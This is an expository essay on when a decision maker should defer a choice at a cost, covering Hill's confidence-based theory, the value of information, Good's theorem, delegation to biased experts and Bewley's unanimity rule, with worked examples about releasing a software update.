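# Choosing or deferring at a cost: when a decision maker should hand a decision to someone else

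## The choice problem: a menu, uncertain results and a price for deferring

In decision theory, deferral means leaving a decision open instead of choosing one of the available options. Someone else may then decide, the same person may decide later, or nobody may decide and things stay as they are. Deferring usually has a drawback. A fund manager charges a fee, for example, and a postponed choice delays whatever depends on it. Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on what the other party knows, and may also depend on how sure the decision maker is about the options.

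Economists have written much more about the other party's knowledge than about the decision maker's own confidence, except in work on why people stick with the status quo. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, addresses this gap in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2015). He starts from the maxim "If you're not sure, say so" and builds a formal theory of when to follow it if deferring costs money.

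### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an uncertain decision with a table. The columns are states, the ways the world might turn out, of which exactly one is true. The decision maker can't control which. The rows are acts, options whose results depend on the true state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it isn't, and the two acts are living on the boat and staying at home. The available acts make up the menu, written A.

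Two kinds of number go into the table. A probability measures, from 0 to 1, how likely the decision maker thinks a state is. A utility measures how much she values an outcome. Thoma gives the year afloat a utility of 200 if the boat holds up and 20 if storms damage it, while the year at home is worth 100 either way. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, with the probabilities of the states as weights:

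EU(a) = p(s₁) · u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) · u(a, s₂) + …

If the chance that the boat is seaworthy is one half, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has an expected utility of 100, so the boat is the better choice under the theory.

Thoma calls her own table "hopelessly underspecified" because it leaves out, for instance, whether she will have enough money for the year. Every usable table leaves things out. Thoma reports one defence of small tables, that they are good enough if the decision maker has good reason to think the full table would lead to the same answer.

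On any ordinary menu, expected utility ranks one act highest or several acts equal highest, even when the probabilities are little more than guesses. The boat beats home by 110 to 100 whether the 50% comes from a surveyor's report or a guess. So under this rule, a decision maker who expects nobody to know more than she does, now or later, has no reason to pay to defer.

### Adding a price

Hill pairs each menu A with a price of deferral, x, and describes the decision maker's behaviour by a choice correspondence, γ(A, x). This returns either the acts in A that she is willing to choose or the single answer "defer, and pay x". It may return several acts, because she may find them equally good, but it never returns an act and deferral together.

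Under Hill's assumptions about γ, a decision maker who is willing to choose from a menu when deferring costs £10 is still willing when it costs £20. If every act on the menu has a certain result, she chooses even when deferring is free, because Hill assumes that she is sure of her own tastes and can be unsure only about the world. Where deferral is impossible, one can treat the cost x as prohibitively high.

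γ(A, x) does not describe who takes over after a deferral, what that person knows or which act they pick. Hill leaves these out on purpose, because he first wants to isolate the reasons for deferring that lie in the decision itself. An analysis of most real cases has to include them.

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, uses a simpler notation that leaves out the price. The set of chosen options can be empty, and C(A) = ∅ means that the decision maker has deferred. To show why deferral isn't just another option, he compares two insurance customers. One keeps the policy she already has, while the other has no policy and doesn't buy one. Both stay where they were, but the first has chosen an option on the menu, possibly because she likes it best. The second has chosen nothing, and may well think being uninsured is worse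 than every policy on offer.

### Who ends up with the decision

The most familiar recipient is another person, such as a portfolio manager or a doctor. The economics of delegation deals with this case.

A decision maker can also defer to their own later self. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) studied this in the laboratory in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They showed people menus of headsets and let one group answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant faced one of the menus again, drawn at random, and had to choose. One in four won the headset. A winner who had deferred on that menu lost £1 of a £7 endowment in the first experiment, and £0.50 of £8 in the second. Choosing early and then switching cost more, £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. The experimenters modelled these charges on a shop with a strict returns policy, where changing one's mind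 costs much more than waiting.

It is also possible that nobody takes the decision and the status quo stands, which Hill calls deferral to nature. Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeat an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and went home with neither, although he would happily have bought one had it been the only one there. As with the insurance customers, an observer who sees someone stay with the status quo cannot tell whether that person chose it or deferred without knowing what was on the menu.

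Asking a question differs from all of these because the asker keeps the decision. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study AI agents that carry out tasks for a person but lack some information. In one of their examples, a coding agent is building a shop's checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person supplies that fact and the agent goes on building. In their model, the agent can work on other parts of the job or search old records for the answer while it waits, and it can withdraw the question if the search succeeds. A decision maker who defers, however, agrees in advance that the other party may choose an act the decision maker would not have chosen.

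In practice, handing over a choice and asking a question overlap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work and turns to its user. In 35% of cases it offers a choice between several approaches, which comes close to handing over a menu. In 13% it asks the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 11% are requests for approval before an action, which fall between the two because the agent has picked an act but the user can veto it. Claude sorted the cases, so the shares are rough, but they suggest that handing over a choice is routine.

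### What deferring can cost

A fee is the easiest price to observe. *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026), a report for the American fund industry's trade association, puts the average annual charge of actively managed equity mutual funds at 0.64% of the money in them. Index funds, which track a market index, charge 0.05%. On $10,000, that is $64 a year against $5, so an investor pays about $59 a year to have a manager pick shares.

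The cost of deferring is easy to overlook when no money changes hands. Wang and colleagues divide it into several parts. Each period in which a task stays unfinished has a cost, which is higher for urgent tasks. Notifying the person has a cost because it interrupts her, and so does the time she spends answering. If the agent withdraws its question before she gets to it, only the cost of the interruption remains. They also count the cost of the searches the agent runs itself to avoid asking her.

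Deferring can also lose opportunities. An offer can lapse while the decision waits, and the person who receives the decision has other things to do. In the setting that Wang and colleagues describe, one human serves several agents, so a question that an agent could have settled itself may delay another that only the human can answer. The deferral can therefore harm someone who has no part in it. For simplicity, Hill considers only money, but notes that the theory could be extended to other costs, such as time. A single x is a fair summary as long as it includes the delay and the other person's attention.

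### Two kinds of reason to pay

Hill divides the reasons for deferring into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic reasons come from outside the decision itself. For example, the manager knows more about shares, the test results will be in next month, one's tastes may change, or deciding seems less of a chore tomorrow than today. Economists study the first two using the value of information, which is the expected gain from a better-informed choice. An intrinsic reason depends only on the decision maker's own attitude to the options when she chooses, namely that she is not sure enough which is best. Hill (2011), in *Deferral, incomplete preferences and confidence*, had already stated the basic idea that a decision maker defers if and only if her confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. The later theory ranks beliefs by confidence and uses the ranking to put a price on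 deferral.

Hill's leading example is an investor who hands her money to a fund manager although the manager's extra knowledge does not justify the fee. Hill's fund data date from the mid-1990s, but the pattern has lasted. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index over 2025, and 67% did worse in the first half of 2026. Yet according to Li's figures, active funds still held 48% of the money in American long-term funds at the end of 2025. If investors pay only for information, many seem to be overpaying. Hill suggests that they are also paying to avoid a decision they don't feel sure enough to make.

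That is plausible, but the fund figures cannot establish it. How much an investor will pay depends on what she *expects* the manager to know, and she may expect too much. Poor returns are consistent with either that mistake or a lack of confidence. By contrast, Ganti and colleagues report that only 38% of emerging-market funds fell short of their benchmark in the first half of 2026, so a fee for information is easier to defend there, at least over six months.

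In Hill's pension example, there is no better-informed party. American employees with access to a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, have to decide whether to pay into it and how to invest the money. Suppose that everything they could hope to learn in a reasonable time is already available, so they would learn nothing new by waiting. The usual theory of procrastination does not explain a delay well either, since it predicts that people put off a single task less as its importance grows, and retirement saving is important. Hill's explanation is that most people have little confidence in their judgement about investments. He acknowledges that this does not quite rule out procrastination, because the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin have a version of the theory with several competing tasks, in which people do put off the important ones.

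Perhaps the purest case is the person who consults a horoscope before a hard decision. Hill remarks that even many believers would not rate the information very highly.

Gerasimou lists three obstacles to choosing besides doubt about the state of the world: none of the options is good enough, they are hard to compare, or there are too many of them. Schelling had trouble weighing the merits of the two encyclopedias, though he presumably knew well enough what was in them. Hill's theory does not cover his case because it assumes that the decision maker is certain of her tastes.

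### A software update

Suppose the head of a software team has to decide whether to release an update. The update is either sound or faulty, and she cannot tell which. If she releases it and it is sound, the company gains 100; if it is faulty, the company loses 300. If she holds it back, nothing changes.

| | Update is sound | Update is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −300 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

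This is a small table in Thoma's sense. "Faulty" covers everything from a misplaced button to lost customer data, and the single value −300 represents that whole range. Utility is linear in money (each unit gained or lost counts the same), so the sums of money can serve as utilities.

Holding back is an act on the menu, like keeping an insurance policy one already has, so a team head who holds the update back has made a decision. She defers if, for example, she lets a colleague decide whether to release it or puts off the decision until next week. She then pays x whether the update turns out to be sound or faulty.

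Her best estimate of the probability that the update is sound is 0.8. Releasing it therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 20, against 0 for holding back. For any probability p that the update is sound, the expected utility of releasing is 100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300, which is zero at p = 0.75 and positive above it. This threshold corresponds to odds of three to one, because a faulty release loses three times as much utility as a sound one gains.

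## Working out what the other party's knowledge is worth

Suppose the team head can hand the release to a colleague who will test the update before deciding. Nobody knows yet what the tests will show. The head can still work out what they are worth to her, because she can list the possible results and ask what her colleague would do after each one. Working out this value of information takes five steps:

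1. List the signals that the other party may receive, and give each a probability.
2. For each signal, work out how likely the states would be in the light of it.
3. Find the act with the highest expected utility under those revised probabilities.
4. Average these highest expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of its signal.
5. Subtract the expected utility of the best act available now, and compare the difference with the price.

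### A perfect tester and one who is right 90% of the time

If the tests are perfect, the colleague gets a signal that the update is sound with probability 0.8 and releases it, for a gain of 100. With probability 0.2 the signal is that the update is faulty, and the colleague holds it back, for 0. The average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The head, choosing now, would release the update and expect 20, so perfect tests are worth 80 − 20 = 60 to the head. All of that comes from the faulty case, where the colleague avoids a loss of 300 that has probability 0.2, and 0.2 × 300 = 60.

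Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the colleague's verdict is right 90% of the time, whether the update is sound or faulty. The probability of a "sound" verdict is then 0.74, which is the sum of 0.72 for a sound update judged correctly (0.8 × 0.9) and 0.02 for a faulty update judged incorrectly (0.2 × 0.1). The probability of a "faulty" verdict is 0.26, which is the sum of 0.08 for a sound update judged incorrectly (0.8 × 0.1) and 0.18 for a faulty update judged correctly (0.2 × 0.9).

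| Verdict | Probability of the verdict | Probability that the update is sound | Expected utility of releasing | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973 | ≈ 89.2 | Release |
| "Faulty" | 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.308 | ≈ −176.9 | Hold back |

The average is 0.74 × 89.2 + 0.26 × 0 = 66, so the colleague's knowledge is worth 66 − 20 = 46. This is 14 less than the perfect tester's 60 because the colleague makes errors. The colleague holds back a sound update with probability 0.08, which lowers the average by 8, and releases a faulty one with probability 0.02, which lowers it by 6.

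If a colleague's verdict is right with probability r, her tests are worth 140r − 80 when r is above about 0.57, and nothing when r is between 0.5 and 0.57. For example, if she is right only 55% of the time, a "faulty" verdict lowers the probability that the update is sound from 0.8 to about 0.77, which is above the 0.75 threshold for releasing it. She therefore releases the update whatever the tests show, which the head could have done without deferring to her.

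The accuracy in this calculation is the head's own estimate. If she believes her colleague is right 90% of the time and the true figure is 70%, she will pay up to 46 for something worth 18.

### The formula and the demand value

Hill writes the calculation with the price inside it. The value of deferring from menu A at price x is

VIₓ(A) = Σᵢ q(i) · max Eᵢ[u(h − x)] − max E[u(h)]

where both maxima run over the acts h in A. The probability of signal i is q(i), Eᵢ is the average under the probabilities that the other party holds after that signal, and E is the average under the decision maker's present ones. In the first term, x comes off every outcome. She defers if VIₓ(A) is positive and chooses if it is zero or less.

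The demand value of deferral is the highest price the head would pay to defer, which is the z that solves VI_z(A) = 0. In the update example, utility is linear in money, so we can subtract the price directly to get VIₓ(A) = 66 − x − 20 = 46 − x, and the demand value is 46. At a price of 30 the head should defer, and at 50 she should choose for herself. If money matters more to the company when it has just lost 300, paying x reduces utility more in some states than in others, and one has to find z by solving the equation.

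### Free information never hurts, on certain assumptions

None of the values so far was negative before the price was subtracted, and a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good explains why. For someone who maximises expected utility and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, deciding after a free observation is never worse in expectation than deciding now. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected forerunner of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in the note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

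The proof takes a few lines. Let a* be the best act now. It will still be on the menu after the signal, so the best act at that point is at least as good:

max Eᵢ[u(h)] ≥ Eᵢ[u(a*)] for every signal i.

When we average both sides over the signals, the left side becomes the value of deciding with the information. The right side becomes E[u(a*)], the value of choosing now, because the revised probabilities average out to the present ones. (In the example, 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8.) So deciding with the information is worth at least as much as choosing now, and strictly more if at least one signal that might arrive would make some other act better than a*.

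Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes the observation is free and that making it doesn't change the state or spoil the available acts. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello lights the match to check that it is dry, so it is useless when the moment comes. Observation can also spoil an act less completely, as when a software team tests an update for so long that a rival releases one first.

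The decision maker must also be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who understands the evidence perfectly but always chooses the worst available act would do better without it.

Finally, the proof requires a decision theory in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. Evidential decision theory violates this condition because it values an act partly as evidence about the state. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. A psychologist whose predictions are fairly reliable has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. The theorist would refuse a free look inside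 first, because anyone who looked would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The algebra is sound, so any counterexample has to violate one of these assumptions. A person or an AI agent for whom one fails may have good reason to refuse free information.

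The theorem holds even if nobody can put the signal into words. Skyrms shows that it is enough for the decision maker to expect her probabilities to change in a way she now regards as learning. For example, on the supposition that she will later give the update a 0.9 chance of being sound, she gives it a 0.9 chance now. She can meet this condition even if she expects to receive no news and only to think harder.

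### When the other party wants something else

When someone else makes the decision, the proof needs two more assumptions. The first is that the decision maker would accept the other party's probabilities if she had the same evidence. The second is that the two want the same things. Hill builds both assumptions into the simple formula.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and others about the first assumption. When the two parties share aims, a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" the other party. This means that whenever she learns that the other party expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. A colleague whose tests are right 90% of the time but who believes they are right only 55% of the time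 fails this condition. The colleague will release the update whatever the tests show, so her good tests are worth nothing to the head.

If the two parties' aims differ, the third step of the calculation changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) gives the general form, in which the other party picks the act that is best by *their* utility after each signal, and the decision maker values that act by the decision maker's own. The proof of Good's theorem then fails at its first line, because the act the other party picks may be worse for the decision maker than a*.

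Suppose the colleague who is right 90% of the time cares about the company's gains and losses as the head does, but also gets a personal bonus worth 250 for releasing the update, whether it is sound or not. After a "sound" verdict, she releases it. After a "faulty" verdict, releasing has an expected utility of −176.9 for the company but −176.9 + 250 = 73.1 for the colleague, so she still releases it. The head ends up with 20, the same as if the head had released the update without her, so the colleague is worth 20 − 20 = 0. At a price of 30, the head is left with 20 − 30 = −10, compared with 66 − 30 = 36 with an unbiased colleague.

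Delegation can also do harm even when it is free. If the head thought the update had a 0.7 probability of being sound, she would hold it back and get 0. The colleague would still release it after either verdict, for an expected payoff of −20.

The size of the bias matters only if it changes a decision. With a bonus of 150, the colleague would still hold back after a "faulty" verdict and would be worth the full 46. Better information can also make a bias harmless. A perfect tester with the bonus of 250 knows when releasing would cost the company 300, so she holds back and is worth the full 60.

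Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in general terms. To be willing to hand over *every* decision to someone with other aims, a decision maker would need to agree with them almost perfectly, but handing over a particular kind of decision can make sense despite a good deal of disagreement. They also point out that the other party may have options that the decision maker lacks. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can reach three boxes and Bob five. The boxes she can reach are worth about 0.67 on average and his about 1.9, because his two extra boxes are good ones. Hill's formula leaves this out because it keeps the set of options fixed.

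Another of their examples includes a fee. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut. For $50, Bob will decide for her after seeing one of the amounts that is *not* in the box. One time in four he sees the −$400, and opening the box then brings $116.67 on average. If he sees any other amount, Alice would want the box left shut. If Bob shared her aims, he would therefore be worth 116.67 / 4, or about $29, to her. But in the example he weighs money by its square root, so that $225 counts as 15 and −$400 as −20. He therefore also opens the box after seeing the $25, which loses Alice $25 on average and lowers his worth to about $23.

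So Alice should keep her $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should pay, but they subtract the fee from the value of the box's contents, which credits Bob with avoiding a $450 loss when he doesn't open a box containing −$400. Alice owes a flat fee whether or not Bob opens the box, and without him she would have lost nothing.

### How much freedom to give a biased expert

A decision maker who distrusts an expert's aims can still use the expert's knowledge by limiting what the expert may choose. Economists have studied this since Bengt Holmström's 1978 dissertation and 1984 paper. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, set out his standard case. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the expert sees it. The decision is also a number, such as the size of a budget. The decision maker wants it to equal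 the state, while the expert wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and their ideal. Neither can pay the other.

If the decision maker decides alone, her best choice is 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12. If she lets the expert decide freely, every decision is too high by b and her loss is b². Full freedom therefore beats deciding alone only if b is below about 0.29. A ceiling of 1 − b on the expert's decision does better than full freedom because it limits how far the expert can overshoot near the top of the range. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the classical result that the average loss with the best ceiling is b² − (4/3)b³ for b up to 1/2, and that beyond this the decision maker should ignore the expert.

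The difference between the two losses is what the expert is worth:

1/12 − b² + (4/3)b³

An expert with no bias is worth 1/12, or about 0.083. An expert with a bias of b = 0.25 is worth half that, about 0.042, and one with b = 0.5 is worth nothing. If consulting an expert costs 0.05, the unbiased expert is worth consulting and the one with a bias of 0.25 is not, although both know the same things. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises Holmström as saying that the closer the expert's preferences are to the decision maker's, the more freedom the expert should have.

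More knowledge can make the other party less useful to the decision maker. Anesi and Seidmann compare a full expert with an "amateur" who has the same bias but cannot tell some of the states apart. With four or more states and a moderate bias, the decision maker strictly prefers some amateur to the full expert. Good's theorem would rule this out if the expert and the amateur both shared her aims.

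All these figures assume that the decision maker knows how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst state. The best fixed rule lets the expert decide freely if b is at most 1/2, and gives the expert no say otherwise. Drawing the rule at random does better. At b = 1/2, the best fixed rule can lose 1/4. If the decision maker instead imposes a decision of 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the expert choose anything from 1/2 to 1, her expected loss is never more than 3/16. The best rule overall always offers a low default and forbids small departures from it, so the expert moves away from the default only when the case for it is strong.

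She could also ask for advice and keep the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that handing over control is better than asking as long as the conflict of aims is small relative to her own uncertainty, because a biased adviser blurs the advice. This advantage disappears when the choice is simply yes or no, as it is with the update. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study an expert who gains extra from acceptance. If the decision maker has no information of her own and would follow the advice, asking and delegating lead to the same result. If the bias is so large that she would ignore the advice, asking is better, because delegating would bind her to it. Asking is also better if she has some private information, because she can weigh the recommendation against what she knows. In these models, then, keeping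 the final say on a release does not leave the head worse off, apart from the time it takes her.

### What the calculation leaves out

Under this method, the other party's choice of act matters only through its effect on expected utility. The head would have released the update, and her colleague will hold it back with probability 0.26. She should not count that chance of disagreement as a drawback or a benefit in itself. If she minds being overruled, or would enjoy being rid of the decision, she has to enter that as a separate utility or cost.

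Feeling sure is a more complicated matter, because the word has two meanings. One can be sure that the update is sound, in the sense of giving it a high probability, and this has a large effect on what the colleague is worth:

| Probability that the update is sound | Value of choosing now | Value with the colleague (right 90% of the time) | Worth of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
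| 0.75 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 66 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

Her knowledge is worth most at 0.75, where the head's two acts are equally good and either verdict would decide between them. Above about 0.96, the head would go ahead with the release even after a "faulty" verdict, so her knowledge is worth nothing.

A decision maker can also be more or less sure of the probability itself. Suppose two team heads both say 0.8, the first from records of a thousand similar updates, of which 800 were sound, and the second from a hunch. The hunch may well be easier to shift, so if the colleague can look up the company's records as well as run the tests, the second head expects to gain more from the colleague and should pay more. The formula already includes that difference, through the signals and the probabilities that follow them. But if the colleague can only run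 the tests, and both heads trust these to be right 90% of the time, every number in the calculation is the same for both, and each should pay up to 46 for the information alone. The second head may still be far more uncomfortable about deciding, and Hill's theory allows her to pay extra for that reason.

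## Deciding whether one is sure enough, and what to do when deferring costs too much

A team head whose probability of 0.8 is based on a hunch would probably admit that 0.75 or 0.85 is nearly as good a guess. Economists describe such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the head's set runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The expected utility of releasing the update, 400p − 300, then ranges from −20 to 60, while the expected utility of holding back is 0 for every p in the set.

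### Bewley's unanimity rule

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, proposes a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities, C. A decision maker prefers act f to act g if and only if f has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set:

f ≻ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

One can imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities and an act wins only if everyone votes for it. The member who holds 0.7 would keep the update back and the member who holds 0.9 would release it, so the head has no preference.

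Bewley reaches this unanimity rule by dropping completeness, the assumption in expected utility theory that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. He proves that anyone who satisfies the remaining assumptions behaves as if she had a set of probabilities and required unanimity among them. If the set has only one member, she maximises expected utility as usual.

Bewley fills the gaps in the head's preferences by assuming inertia, which means she stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in her set. If a bet pays £1 when the update is sound, she will buy it for less than £0.70 or sell it for more than £0.90, but she won't trade at prices in between. Bewley thinks this is why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Two people with such sets will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above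 the other's highest.

Inertia protects the head from a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Gaps in preferences are supposed to expose people to such pumps. Suppose she owns a contract that pays what a release would pay. Without inertia, her lack of preference might lead her to swap it for a contract that always pays 0, and then swap that for the release contract minus 5, leaving her 5 poorer than when she started. With inertia she makes neither swap, because neither is an improvement under every probability.

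Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not a requirement of it. He gives an example in which inertia and poor planning together leave someone worse off. A borrower expects an income of either 3 or 5, and puts the probability of the lower figure between 1/6 and 1/3. There is a small chance that an insurer will later offer cover against the low income. If he ignores that chance when he takes out the loan, he will turn down the insurance if it is offered, because buying it is not better under every probability in his range. If he had allowed for the offer from the start, he could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure, which is better under every probability in that range.

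### Why unanimity gives no price

The head can use unanimity to decide when to defer, but it doesn't measure how much deferring is worth to her. She has no preference between deciding and deferring if her set runs from 0.74 to 0.9, where the low end is just short of the 0.75 needed for a release, or if it runs from 0.1 to 0.99, where she knows next to nothing. Multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand wouldn't change that. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) compares Bewley's rule with a stricter one, which ranks one option above another only if its worst case beats the other's best case. The stricter rule leaves more pairs of options unranked, and it also doesn't measure how much better one option is than another.

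Suppose the head treats deferral as one more act and asks how much to pay for it. If she defers to the status quo and pays x, she ends up with −x whether the update is sound or faulty. Holding back gives her 0 in both states, so it is better than deferring at any positive price. If she defers to a colleague instead, she has to specify what the colleague knows, and the problem again becomes one of calculating the value of information.

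Hill considers this the central conceptual problem for a theory in which people defer only because they are unsure. His response starts from a weakness in the single set C, which treats being sure as all-or-nothing. A judgement is disregarded unless it holds for every probability in C. If confidence comes in degrees, one can also ask how much confidence a decision requires, and Hill uses the answer to assign a cost to deferral.

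### Degrees of confidence

Hill replaces the single set with a confidence ranking, a family of nested sets that each correspond to a level of confidence. The decision maker holds a judgement, such as "the update is at least 75% likely to be sound", at a given level if it is true of every probability in that level's set. Larger sets stand for more confidence because fewer judgements hold throughout a larger set, and those are the ones she is surest of.

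Hill (2013) illustrates this in *Confidence and decision* with an engineer who estimates the probability that a nuclear reactor part will fail under extreme conditions. Her 95% confidence interval is 0.0002 to 0.0005, and her 99% interval is 0.00005 to 0.00065. If she has only these data, she should be more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002, because the whole 99% interval is below 0.00065 but part of it is below 0.0002.

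The head of the software team can build her own ranking in the same way. Suppose she has records of 60 similar updates, of which 48 were sound. The usual formula for a proportion gives roughly these intervals:

| Level of confidence | Probability that the update is sound | Expected utility of releasing | Unanimous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.80 | 20 | Release |
| 50% | 0.77 to 0.83 | 8 to 32 | Release |
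| 67% | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0 to 40 | Release |
| 95% | 0.70 to 0.90 | −20 to 60 | None |
| 99% | 0.67 to 0.93 | −32 to 72 | None |

The percentages are only labels, since Hill's theory uses only the order of the sets. The smallest set contains a single probability, the centre, which reflects all the head's beliefs, including those she barely trusts. Hill calls someone with a centre a "Bayesian with confidence". If pressed, she can put one number on any event, though she may have little confidence in it. Hill doesn't think everyone has a centre, and assumes one mainly to make his theory easier to compare with the standard ones.

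The head whose 0.8 comes from a thousand past updates has an interval with the same centre, but her 99% interval runs only from about 0.77 to 0.83. Releasing is therefore the better choice at every level in the table.

### How much confidence a decision calls for

The cautiousness coefficient, D(A), gives the set that the decision maker considers appropriate for a menu A. Hill's maxim is that higher stakes call for more confidence.

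In his example, a regional governor has to decide whether to permit a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor considers one in 100,000 a fair upper estimate of the probability that the fumes will reach the fields, and he gives permission. The project falls through, and another developer wants to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is just as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer willing to rely on the estimate.

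Hill restates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If he trusts his advisers, its expected value is at least $9,989.90, and he accepts it. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. For this bet he uses only what he knows for certain. The probability of red could then be as high as 0.01 and the expected value as low as −$100,000, so he refuses. A governor who maximised expected utility and valued every dollar equally would take both bets or neither.

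In that paper, the stakes of an act are its worst possible result. In the later theory of deferral, one menu instead has higher stakes than another if the decision maker's behaviour shows that she requires more confidence to choose from it.

Two people can hold the same beliefs with the same confidence and still disagree about how much confidence a decision requires. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, imagines Ann and Bob considering a billion-dollar bet on drawing a black ball from an urn they know very little about. Ann wants to allow for every probability from 0 to 1, while Bob is content with 0.25 to 0.75. Hill considers this a difference of taste, because Ann also believes the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75 but does not want to rest such a large decision on that belief. He therefore recommends that, for public decisions, experts supply the confidence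 ranking and policy makers supply the cautiousness coefficient.

People can also be unsure what they want, like Schelling with his two encyclopedias. *Confidence in preferences* (Hill, 2012) models this with nested sets of preference orderings instead of probabilities. Someone may be confident that she would sacrifice one life to save a hundred, less confident that she would do it to save five, and have no idea whether to save a gifted musician or a talented economist. She defers if the importance of the decision exceeds her confidence in the preference it depends on. The model assigns each menu a level of importance but doesn't include a price of deferral.

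### The rule in three cases

The last ingredient is the cost of deciding, c(D(A)), the disutility of choosing without the confidence that the decision calls for. The more confidence a decision calls for, the higher this cost. Hill describes it as psychological. With it, he can say what the decision maker does when she faces menu A and deferring costs x:

1. If some act in A is at least as good as all the others under every probability in D(A), she chooses it.
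2. If there is no such act and c(D(A)) ≤ −u(−x), she chooses the act with the highest expected utility under the centre.
3. Otherwise she defers and pays x.

The term −u(−x) is the disutility of paying x, on a scale where u(0) = 0. In the update example, where utility is linear in money, it equals x.

Suppose that, with a possible loss of 300, the head requires the 95% level, so D(A) is the set from 0.7 to 0.9, and that her cost of deciding at this level, the discomfort of choosing, is 30. No act wins unanimously, so the first case does not apply. She defers if deferring costs less than 30. If it costs 30 or more, she uses her best estimate of 0.8 and releases the update, for an expected utility of 20.

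She might instead consider a trial release to a tenth of the customers, which would gain 10 or lose 30. If she requires only the 50% level for stakes this small, releasing is better than not releasing at every probability from 0.77 to 0.83, so she goes ahead even if deferring has no downside. The head with a thousand records does the same with the full release.

### What the axioms require

Nobody can directly observe a person's confidence ranking or cost of deciding. Hill therefore gives ten conditions, on choices and deferrals alone, that hold exactly when a person follows the rule.

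Several of these axioms compare a menu with a *version* of it, in which each act f is replaced by αf + (1 − α)h, a lottery that gives f with probability α and otherwise a fixed act h. If α = 0.1 and h is holding back the update, the full release becomes equivalent to the trial release. The axioms also depend on whether a price is *motivating*. A price is motivating for a menu if, for some version of the menu, the decision maker would defer if deferring were free but chooses for herself when it costs that price. For the update, 30 is a motivating price.

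**Contraction** requires that an act among the best on a long menu still be among the best after other acts drop out. If a head would release the update when she could also hold it back or run a trial, she should still release it when the trial is not available. Economists know the condition from Amartya Sen's work on ordinary choice. Hill applies it only at prices that are not motivating, so that it covers choices the head makes because she is sure enough, not those she makes to save the fee.

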